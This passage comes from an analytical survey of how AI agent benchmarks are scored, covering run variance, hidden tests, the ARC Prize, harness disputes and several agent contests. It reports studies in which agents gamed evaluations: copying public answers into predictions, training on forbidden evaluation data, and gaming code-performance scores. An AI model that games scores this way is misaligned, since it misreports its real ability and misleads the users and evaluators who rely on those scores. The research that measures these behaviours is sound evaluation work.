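An agent's score can also vary between runs even when the agent is unchanged. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The agents could check their work on 100,000 labelled flights from 2006 and were scored on a hidden set of a million flights from the same year. In the main study, the researchers ran each of six agent-model combinations 52 times under the same settings.

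The average scores of the six combinations spanned 0.0095 on the AUC scale. Scores from identical runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, slightly more than that range. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent scored higher 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably distinguishing two agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

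Scores on benchmarks with many tasks vary less between runs because much of the luck averages out. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models three times each on 100 investment banking tasks. Each model's scores had a standard deviation of one or two points, and the ranking was the same every time.

Random variation between runs can still matter when agents have similar scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a developer who published the best of ten runs would overstate the agent's average by about 2.3 points.

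In the flight study, a program's score on the labelled flights almost perfectly predicted its rank on the hidden ones. Each run allowed at most 40 counted experiments on a very large evaluation set, which left little opportunity for adaptive overfitting.

The hidden flights did not expose every problem. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, either by training on the labelled evaluation flights or by using information from the whole batch of flights the program was scoring. The seven runs with the highest hidden scores were among them, and removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. Training on the evaluation flights probably improved the predictions, because it gave the program more data from the right year, so a hidden test from that year would reward it even though the rules forbade it.

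The researchers also tested the finished programs on flights from 2007, where the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original. The score on hidden data from 2006 therefore overstated how useful the changes would be a year later. Similarly, a random split would have hidden the harm from the multipliers in the M5 sales contest.

### Pressing an agent for a higher public score

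*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau et al., 2026) tested what an agent does when a user sees only the public score and keeps demanding a better one. The researchers prepared 34 machine learning tasks from old Kaggle datasets. They gave the agent training data and a public evaluation set, both with answers, and kept a private set hidden. After each round, a simulated user told the agent its latest public score and asked for a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

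Thirteen agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. In 403 of them (30%), the agent used the public answers to raise its score without improving the underlying method. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, with no explanation for the difference.) Agents mostly copied the answers into their predictions or trained on them. GPT-5.4 judged the runs and agreed with human reviewers on 197 of 214 sampled rounds. Most of its errors were missed cases, so the true rate may be higher.

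Shortcuts like these can make a public score almost meaningless. In a smaller trial with census data, two agents ran five times each. All ten runs reached a perfect public score, but accuracy on the private cases averaged about 81%.

Agents that did better on the private data also took shortcuts more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Over the full 30 rounds, GPT-5.4 took shortcuts in 97% of its runs and Llama 3.3 70B in none. The rate was 61% for OpenAI's models as a group and 27% for Anthropic's. The correlation comes from only 13 agents in four model families, so it may partly reflect how each company trains its models.

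Chen and colleagues tested whether the user's tone affects how often agents take shortcuts. They ran four strong agents on three tasks, which gave 12 runs per tone. By the fifth round, agents had taken a shortcut in three runs with mild encouragement, nine with insistent demands, and five with abusive messages, though the difference between nine and five could easily be chance. The first shortcut came in round 4 on average with insistent demands, compared with round 20 with mild encouragement. The agents did best on the private data when the user was mild.

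All 12 runs with the default instructions involved a shortcut. The number of runs with shortcuts fell to nine when the instructions included a reminder to treat the public answers as part of a held-out test, and to one when they explicitly banned using those answers for training, tuning or prediction. The ban clearly helped, but with so few runs, the true shortcut rate under it could be from about 2% to 35%.

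In the flight study, where the instructions explained what each file was for and nobody pressured the agents, only 3% of runs broke the data rules. This also suggests that clear rules and less pressure reduce violations, although the models and tasks were different.

The gap between public and private scores does not always reveal a shortcut. On a task about recognising old Japanese characters, an agent that copied the answers scored 1.00 in public and 0.00 in private. Another agent that copied answers, on a Russian text task, scored 1.00 and 0.97 because its ordinary method already worked well on the private cases. Checking what each agent did would expose both shortcuts, but the scores alone would raise suspicion only about the first.

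### From validation scores to other benchmarks

MLE-bench withholds the test answers, so an agent can't copy them from its workspace. The agent picks its final entry by validation score, which often misses the entry with the best test score. *AIRA_2* identifies two more causes of this mismatch, neither of which involves cheating. A bug in the agent's code can inflate the validation score, and a lucky random split of the data can make a weak entry look strong.

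Tests on other benchmarks can show whether an improvement goes beyond such accidents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let one agent repeatedly rewrite another's harness for eight days. Each new version worked on the same research and engineering tasks, guided by public scores. The system kept a version only if its average score on private data beat the best so far. It accepted seven of 99 proposed versions, and the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed another agent over two years, which scored 0.749.

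That rise is weak evidence by itself because of selection bias and because the agent proposing the changes could see the earlier private scores. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested three versions on four outside benchmarks, including 22 tasks from MLE-bench. The final version matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four. All the agents compared used the same model, so contamination is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

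Some of the later gains did not transfer. A version from about halfway through did better than the final one on MLE-bench and on weather forecasting. The weather test was the only one from a field unlike those of the selection tasks, and it had one task with three runs per agent.

The changes also seem to have made the agent more honest, although nobody had selected for that. On separate tasks that involved writing code for graphics chips, it gamed the score in 32% of runs, down from 55% before the changes. The human-designed agent did so in 39%. The transfer results come from one eight-day run by a company that sells such agents, so they need repeating. But they show that a developer can optimise heavily against a benchmark and still get real improvements, at least when it uses private scores to decide which changes to keep.

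### Which sources of inflation each design isolates

The studies used different methods, and each leaves some explanations open.

| Method | What it isolates | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records of runs | Shortcuts taken during the test | Answers the model memorised in training |
| Running an agent that does nothing | Faulty scoring | How much real agents gain from the fault |
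| Asking models to recall old solutions | Contamination | How many points it adds |
| Repeating identical runs | Luck between runs, and the gain from picking the best | Errors that affect every run |
| Comparing public and private cases from one source | Use of public answers and overfitting to them | Flaws shared by both sets, and changes over time |
| Testing on outside benchmarks | Tuning to the original tasks | Whether a fall reflects overfitting or different skills |

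No single method covers everything, and a private set from the same source would share any flaw in the scorer or the task generator.

Agents with tools also break the assumption that developers learn about a test only through its scores. A score on 120 pass/fail tasks can take 121 values, so it contains at most seven bits of information. A file with the answers to 120 yes/no questions contains 120 bits, and an agent can read it in one step. If an agent can learn one bit per question, the union bound gives a margin of at least 59 percentage points, however many questions the test has.

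Leaks of this kind can be accidental. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on identifying passages in recordings of the Quran. In the first part, the failure report that agents received after each attempt included the expected answers. For the second part, the experimenters removed the answers from the report and kept 107 of the 258 recordings for a hidden test.

Even if the tasks stay hidden until the contest starts, an agent with web access can look up the source of any question taken from a published paper. The organiser can prevent this by running agents offline, as in Kaggle's code competitions, and by keeping the answers and the scorer on another machine. But an offline test can't measure how well an agent does research on the web, so a test of that skill needs questions whose answers nobody has published.

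## The ARC Prize record from 2020 to 2026

The contests now called the ARC Prize have run entrants' programs offline on hidden tasks since 2020. The organisers have still replaced their benchmark twice, and they now believe developers can score well on hidden tasks without seeing them, by practising on enough similar ones.

### The puzzles and the games

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs skills it has already practised. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge,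 and each one follows a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but often combines several rules in one task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the contests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take on average about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. Each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two untrained people.

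ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The first of each game's several levels is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

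The foundation divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the contest. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks, 120 private tasks and a much larger public set for practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the live leaderboard in that year's Kaggle contest used the semi-private tasks and the final ranking used the private ones, so even the public score came from tasks the entrants couldn't see. The foundation also sends the semi-private tasks to AI companies, whose retention of such data came into dispute in 2026.

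### What an ARC-AGI-3 score means

A score on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 is roughly the share of tasks solved, but an ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how quickly the agent solved them. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human tester needed, h, by the number the agent needed, a, and squares the result:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among testers who finished the level the first time they played the game. If that figure is 10, an agent that needs 100 actions scores 1% for the level, and one that needs 20 scores 25%. Because the ratio is capped, an agent can't make up for failures on other levels by finding a two-action exploit on one.

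Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. An agent that matches the human figure on three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, whereas one that finishes all five with twice as many actions scores 25%. An overall score of 72.56% could come from an agent that finished every game with 17% more actions than the human figure, or from one that matched the human figure on almost three-quarters of the games and completed no levels in the rest.

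OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the human tests that the average tester scored 48% by this measure.

### Private scores since 2020

The first contest, on Kaggle in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Lab42, an AI organisation, held two more contests, in 2022 and 2023, and the ARC Prize Foundation took over in 2024. The prize-winning entry that year used test-time training, in which a model trains further on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. Nvidia's team, NVARC, used the same technique to win in 2025.

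*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest, and that three other teams also passed the 85% target. The research company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest. The table uses Wilson intervals, which treat each puzzle as either right or wrong.

| Year | Benchmark | Private tasks | Best prize-winning private score | 95% interval |
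|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 100 | About 20% | 13–29% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 100 | 53.5% | 44–63% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 24.03% | 17–32% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 91.25% | 85–95% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 55 | 72.56% | Not applicable |

The gains on each benchmark are much too large to be due to chance. Scores fell between 2024 and 2025 because the contest switched to a harder test. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems of every type scored 2.5 to 3 times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and attributed the gap to fundamental limits on their ability to combine rules. Those limits were not fundamental, since four contest entries passed 85% later the same year.

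Reuse of the private tasks may have inflated the ARC-AGI-1 scores. The foundation acknowledged in its technical report on the 2024 contest that all four contests from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks to score entries. Entrants received thousands of scores on those tasks, and teams submitted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone (ARC Prize, 2024). The best score that year was 55.5%, from a team that could not win a prize because it did not publish its code (ARC Prize, 2024). The statistical theory offers no useful guarantee that scores on 100 tasks are accurate after so many adaptive entries.

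The damage was probably much smaller than the worst case. As with programming tasks, an attacker would have learned very little from submitting random answers. In 2024 the foundation also ran a second leaderboard, with different hidden tasks, for systems that could use commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computing power. Scores there rose at a similar pace, but this is only weak reassurance because the systems were different too.

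The ARC-AGI-2 contests allow a better check because the foundation calibrated the semi-private and private tasks to the same difficulty. A large drop between them would suggest overfitting to the live leaderboard. IntuitionLabs lists NVARC at 27.64%, which is probably its public leaderboard score from 2025. Its private score was 3.6 points lower, or about four tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, so chance alone could easily explain the drop. Selection bias would also tend to make a leader's score fall.

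Chen's winning entry in 2026 scored 91.25% on the private tasks, so its score can have dropped by at most 8.75 points from the public leaderboard. Another entrant, Frieder (2026), reports public scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. These are about the same as the winners' private scores.

The foundation appears to have used the same private tasks in 2025 and 2026, so later entrants could have learnt something from the earlier final scores, but this is very unlikely to explain a rise of 67 points. Entrants also had far better models. NVARC's model had 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas Frieder compressed an openly available 176-billion-parameter model to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of Frieder's model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent checked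 and revised their answers.

### Practising for tasks nobody has seen

The organisers argue that hiding the tasks is no longer enough if they closely resemble the public ones, because a company could prepare for them as follows:

1. Have a model invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeat.

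If a model had practised on millions of puzzles, most hidden tasks would resemble ones it had already seen, and it would seldom have to work out an unfamiliar rule. The organisers believe this domain-specific targeting has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not any company intended it.

Their main evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model each puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, however, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers, so it had evidently seen ARC material in training.

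A model could have picked up the colour code from ordinary web pages, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with many discussions and solutions. The colours therefore don't show how much ARC material was in its training data. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much this exposure raised scores. Some of the preparation has also been open and within the rules. Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024), said OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training set, which the foundation publishes for that purpose, before the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

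The contest entries are better evidence that practice works. NVARC's winning system relied heavily on generated puzzles. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That beat NVARC's winning score from the year before, although a model that small probably can't do much besides ARC puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

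However, CompressARC, another prize-winning project, can solve some of the puzzles without practicing on others first. It starts each puzzle with an untrained network and trains it only on that puzzle. It solved at least 20% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% in ARC-AGI-2. These scores are lower than those of the trained systems, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of practice alone because the methods also differ in other ways.

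### Making the hidden set different

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones, with few game mechanics in common. The public games demonstrate the format, and the foundation doesn't count scores on them as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

The games also have to differ from one another, which makes it harder to prepare for the private set by studying a few public examples. As a practical test, the foundation asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

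The disadvantage is that a drop from public to private games no longer measures overfitting. With the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games used for the foundation's leaderboard. The semi-private games are harder, which could explain the whole difference.

The foundation also tested whether harnesses designed around a few games would help on others. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

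The foundation concludes that a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games, but its own examples support a weaker conclusion. The Duke harness apparently carried over almost perfectly to TR87 and not at all to BP35, and neither was among the three games the researchers had started from. The results show that a harness's performance on a few familiar games is a poor guide to its performance on the rest. They also show that Opus 4.6 could play TR87, even though its score without the harness suggested otherwise.

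Making the private games different doesn't stop developers from training for them. The games still share a grid, a small set of actions and a sequence of levels with no instructions, so a developer can invent thousands of games in that format and train an agent on them. Tufa Labs had been working on the format since at least August 2025, when its agent won a preview contest with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its 72.56% score in 2026 could reflect practice with the format, better general models or both.

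Frieder's account suggests that an agent can do well without much game-specific training. The system keeps notes on each game's rules, including the guesses it has ruled out, and saves useful programs in files. It was not trained on the test games, although one entry switched to a specially trained version of the model after six hours. Frieder credits the result to many design choices rather than any single component.

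### Whether practised skill counts

An agent that has practised on a million puzzles still has to find the rule of each new puzzle. People also practise before exams, and we don't usually call their knowledge fake. Chollet and colleagues describe the rise of AI reasoning as genuine progress and accept that current systems can adapt to tasks somewhat outside their training.

Companies also use practice to prepare models for commercial work. The foundation expects companies' investment in training data and ways of checking answers to determine which fields AI automates next. In fields where companies are willing to make that investment, a score achieved after heavy practice may better predict how a model will perform at the work than a score achieved without practice.

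The foundation objects that such a score doesn't measure what the benchmark is meant to test. The foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to handle problems a system was not prepared for, and human testers solved the games without training or instructions. If an agent first needs a million similar examples, part of the credit belongs to the people who produced them, and the agent may not do as well in a field without them.

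Both positions can be right, because they concern different questions. The main issue is how far practised skill extends, which can be tested by changing the type of task. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025. Three months later, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3, and none of the other leading models the foundation tested scored above 0.50%. But the ARC-AGI-3 games also required abilities that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles didn't, such as exploring and remembering what had happened, and the official harness made remembering unusually difficult. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence that the earlier skill was narrow than they first appear.

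### The dispute over harnesses

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the games and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

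OpenAI reran the model with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between turns, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games, so overfitting can't easily explain the gain. The official score had understated what the model could do in OpenAI's own products.

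The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the new score was not comparable with the official ones, because it came from the easier public games, which the foundation's leaderboard excludes. If the two settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% by the same factor, it would have reached about 22%, still well behind Opus 5.

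In response, Chollet ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, even if they differed between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The foundation has since reported scores for two setups. The first, its standard harness, lets a model carry forward any notes it saves. The second, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the provider's own compaction method. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, and the rest come from Faisal's December report.

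| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | Not reported | – |

The gap for GPT-6 Astra is even larger when both runs use the "high" reasoning setting, at which it scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The table shows its best score with each setup, which it achieved at "max" with the standard harness and at "high" with the adapter.

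The choice of harness can also change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored higher with an adapter than Claude did without one. The standard harness is the same for every model but may suit some much better than others. An adapter is closer to what customers use, although outsiders can't inspect the reasoning it preserves.

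These results also weaken the evidence that ARC-AGI-2 skill was narrow. If GPT-5.4 had gained as much from better settings as GPT-5.6 Sol did, its score would still have been below 1%, so poor memory alone probably doesn't explain its failure. But the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from zero to 97.1% by letting it search its history with code. A model that scores near zero can therefore have a capability that appears only once it has a better way to remember. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. With the provider adapter, scores are now so close to the maximum that the games no longer distinguish the strongest models.

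### Contest entries and frontier models

Contest entries and commercial models face different hidden tasks under very different conditions. Entries have to run offline, which rules out commercial models.

Kaggle entries and commercial systems have very different budgets. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the limit for a Kaggle entry as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, and NVARC's winning run in 2025 cost 20 cents per puzzle. That year's commercial systems scored much higher and cost more. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. A harness from Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about $31. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $19,000 for 55 games, or $342 per game. Frieder's entry for the same benchmark had one graphics card and nine hours in total.

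Contestants also prepare specifically for the benchmark, a practice the foundation tries to exclude from its official leaderboard for general models. A contest score shows how well a team can do on this type of task with an open model, a small budget and months of specialised work, while a leaderboard score shows how well a company's general model does with a much larger budget and, as far as the foundation can tell, no special preparation. The foundation can refuse a specialised harness, but it can't inspect a company's training data for signs of such preparation.

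Tufa Labs' 72.56% is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score of 70.3%, but the contest entry is not necessarily the more capable agent. The two were also tested on different games. If an agent's scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points, choosing a different 55 games would typically change its average by about four points. A forecast that puts both scores on one trend line would mix changes in cost, preparation and tasks with changes in capability.

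Prize rules require the contest winners to publish their code, so the foundation could run their systems on the semi-private games too. This would make the comparison more informative because both kinds of system would have played the same games. Their budgets and preparation would still differ, but the foundation could vary the budget to see how much of the gap remained.

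## What other agent competitions with hidden tasks found

Other organisers have tested agents on hidden tasks, usually in smaller contests than the ARC Prize. The best scores range from 7.5% to about 90%. Much of that range comes from rules about which models and how much computing power entrants could use.

### The AssetOpsBench challenge

In autumn 2025, a team led by IBM researchers ran a contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, mainly the chillers that cool large buildings. An agent might have to download a week of sensor readings, list the faults a temperature sensor could reveal, or work out which repairs to combine in one visit. Every entry ran on the same language model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, so teams could compete only on the harness. In the planning track, they rewrote the instructions for breaking a request into steps, and in the execution track, they changed the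 code that carried them out.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered but only 11 received a final ranking, which required a valid entry in both tracks. The public leaderboard used 11 scenarios and the final test used 11 others. Entrants saw neither set of questions, but each team could submit up to 50 times, and after each submission the server returned six yes/no judgements on every public scenario. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry in each track on the hidden scenarios.

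| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries tested on both sets | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Mean change | −11.3 | −1.4 |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". Thirteen teams are too few to show that. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public scores could have been moderately informative. The scores were also very coarse, since one scenario was worth 9.1 points and the 13 teams had only five different scores.

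Even a sound leaderboard could have produced a low correlation here. The published pass rates for each scenario suggest that luck between runs could give an average agent's score a standard deviation of up to about 11 points. The agents shared a model and a planner, so their true success rates could plausibly have had a standard deviation of only five points. If so, and if luck contributed the full 11 points, the expected correlation would be 5²/(5² + 11²), or 0.17, and it would take about 270 teams to distinguish that reliably from zero. In planning, the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.36 to 0.87, so public scores there helped predict hidden ones.

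### Why the planning scores fell

Selecting the best-scoring submissions could by itself have caused the 11-point fall in planning, although the fall looks like overfitting to the public scenarios. Teams finished about seven submissions for each entry that went on to the hidden test. If seven equally good submissions had independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best score would be about 15 points too high on average.

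The combined averages for both tracks fit this explanation. Across all submissions, agents completed 43% of the public scenarios. The selected entries averaged 54% on the public scenarios but 47% on the hidden ones. If the two sets were equally hard, about a third of the selected entries' 11-point lead over the average submission was real. Patel and colleagues see no sign of overfitting because they compare the 43% with the 47%. That comparison is misleading because the first figure includes every early failure, while the second covers only the teams' best entries.

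The hidden set also had a lower ceiling. In more than 240 runs per scenario, agents never solved two of the 11 public scenarios and solved another only about twice, which explains why public planning scores stopped at 72.7, or eight scenarios. Agents never solved four of the 11 hidden scenarios, which limited hidden scores to 63.6, so a team with the top public score had to lose at least nine points. One of those four was a question about which types of time series analysis the software supported. All 35 runs failed it on every measure of quality, including clarity, although agents had answered a similar public question correctly 79% of the time. Patel and colleagues think the agents declined to act, but a fault in the test could produce the same result.

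Most of the hidden questions listed in the paper's appendix are close variants of the public ones, about chillers at the same site, even though the main text describes the hidden scenarios as coming from unseen classes of equipment. Unseen equipment would be another reason to expect scores to fall. One public question asked which faults of Chiller 6 its supply temperature could reveal, and the hidden version asked which ones temperature sensors could reveal. The hidden set also includes two pairs of nearly identical questions. Apart from the four questions that no agent solved, it contained only about five distinct ones.

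### How the weighting decided the winner

Hidden scores had little influence on the final ranking. In each track, the public score counted for 60%, the hidden score for 30% and semantic similarity for 10%. The organisers left semantic similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. They then combined the tracks, weighting planning at 40% and execution at 60%.

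A team called Smart Maintenance Crew beat WaterLevel by 0.23 points, and third and fourth place were 0.001 points apart. Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking with 80 combinations of track weights and scales for the similarity measure, and a different team won in 56% of them.

The official winner solved only five of the 11 hidden scenarios in each track. If only hidden scores had counted, with the same track weights, it would have had 45 points, WaterLevel 55, and BlueCube, which finished fourth, 60. Those gaps amount to one or two scenarios per track, so a hidden-only ranking would not have reliably identified the best agent either. But the organisers gave public scores twice the weight of hidden ones, which kept much of the inflation that a hidden test is meant to remove.

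### The K Prize

The K Prize is a Kaggle contest for coding agents. In *Konwinski Prize* (2024), Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski offered $1 million for the first open-source system to score above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench. According to his *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025), 616 teams entered the first round. After entries closed on 12 March 2025, the organisers built the final test from problems newly reported on GitHub. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, scored 7.5% and received $50,000.

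The best score on SWE-bench Verified was then about 75%. All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results* reports that Konwinski was unsure whether the gap came from contamination of the older benchmark or the difficulty of the new tasks. Both may have contributed, but the entrants also had weaker models. Konwinski told TechCrunch, in *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, that the contest ran offline with limited computing power and so favoured smaller, open models. The top commercial models could not take part in an offline contest, although Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* attributed the 7.5% to "top AI models".

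The K Prize winner's score was a tenth of the best SWE-bench Verified score, and differences in model strength probably account for much of that gap. In the SWE-rebench comparison, no model lost as much as half its score on new tasks, and one modest open model scored below 5% even on SWE-bench Verified.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prizes on Kaggle allow a more direct comparison, because commercial models have attempted problems from this contest, which was designed for open models. Entrants' systems try to solve 50 hidden math problems with whole-number answers. Many are simple agents that write and run code. The winners solved 29 problems in 2024 and 34 in 2025.

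Nvidia's team won the 2025 contest, in which entries had five hours on four modest graphics processors. Nvidia's *Math Test?* reports that the team's public score had stopped improving in the final days, before the team placed first on the private problems. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that commercial models given enough computing power solved all 50 problems in a separate 2025 evaluation. The winning score of 34 therefore greatly understated what AI could do on such problems at the time.

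In the third contest, entries had five hours on one H100, a much more powerful processor. The top leaderboard score was 46 in April 2026, before the final results. Nitarach, a competitor, submitted the same system 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42, averaging 39.3. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the system's average by almost three problems. A new prompt that told the model to start by writing code scored 41 on its first run, but 38 and 34 on the next two.

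Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. With the same harness and the same number of attempts per problem, a smaller model from the same developer solved 31 problems on average, about eight fewer than the larger model. Two other open models scored 23 each, though with different numbers of attempts. None of Nitarach's changes to the prompts or sampling settings reliably improved on the original system.

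Entrants also had very little computing time for each problem. Five hours on an H100 allows six minutes for each of 50 problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It used about 4,800 processor-hours on six problems, or 800 hours each, and scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. The scores are not comparable because the olympiad requires full proofs, but the system used about 8,000 times as much computing time per problem.

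The olympiad system's own checks had accepted a proof for each of the six problems, but the official graders gave two of those proofs only one point out of seven.

In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced another contest with tighter rules. Entrants may use only three families of fully open models, and experts grade proofs of just six problems. A low score there would be weak evidence about the best commercial systems.

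### The same unpublished problems for open and commercial models

In October 2026, First Proof gave five systems, including open and commercial models, the same ten research problems in mathematics, which people had solved but not published. Each system had one attempt per problem, and about 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026).

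ProofCouncil, a harness that combined several commercial models, solved nine of the ten First Proof problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for a total of $36. A system based on the open model Kimi K3 solved none, although it cost about $2,000 to run. Contamination is unlikely to explain the commercial systems' success because the solutions were unpublished. The harnesses differed and the sample is small, but the 95% Wilson intervals for zero and seven correct answers (0–28% and 40–89%) don't overlap. If First Proof had admitted only open models, the winning score could have been zero, even though commercial systems solved most of the problems.

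### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, had less restrictive rules. Teams built systems that had to work without human help to find and repair security flaws in real open-source software. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on older ones, so models could not have memorised the repairs. In the semifinal, according to DARPA (2024), the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15.

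Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. DARPA reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, and found 18 others that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 known flaws instead of 63, which lowers the share found from 86% to 77%. Both percentages combine the successes of all seven teams, so neither measures how well any one system did.

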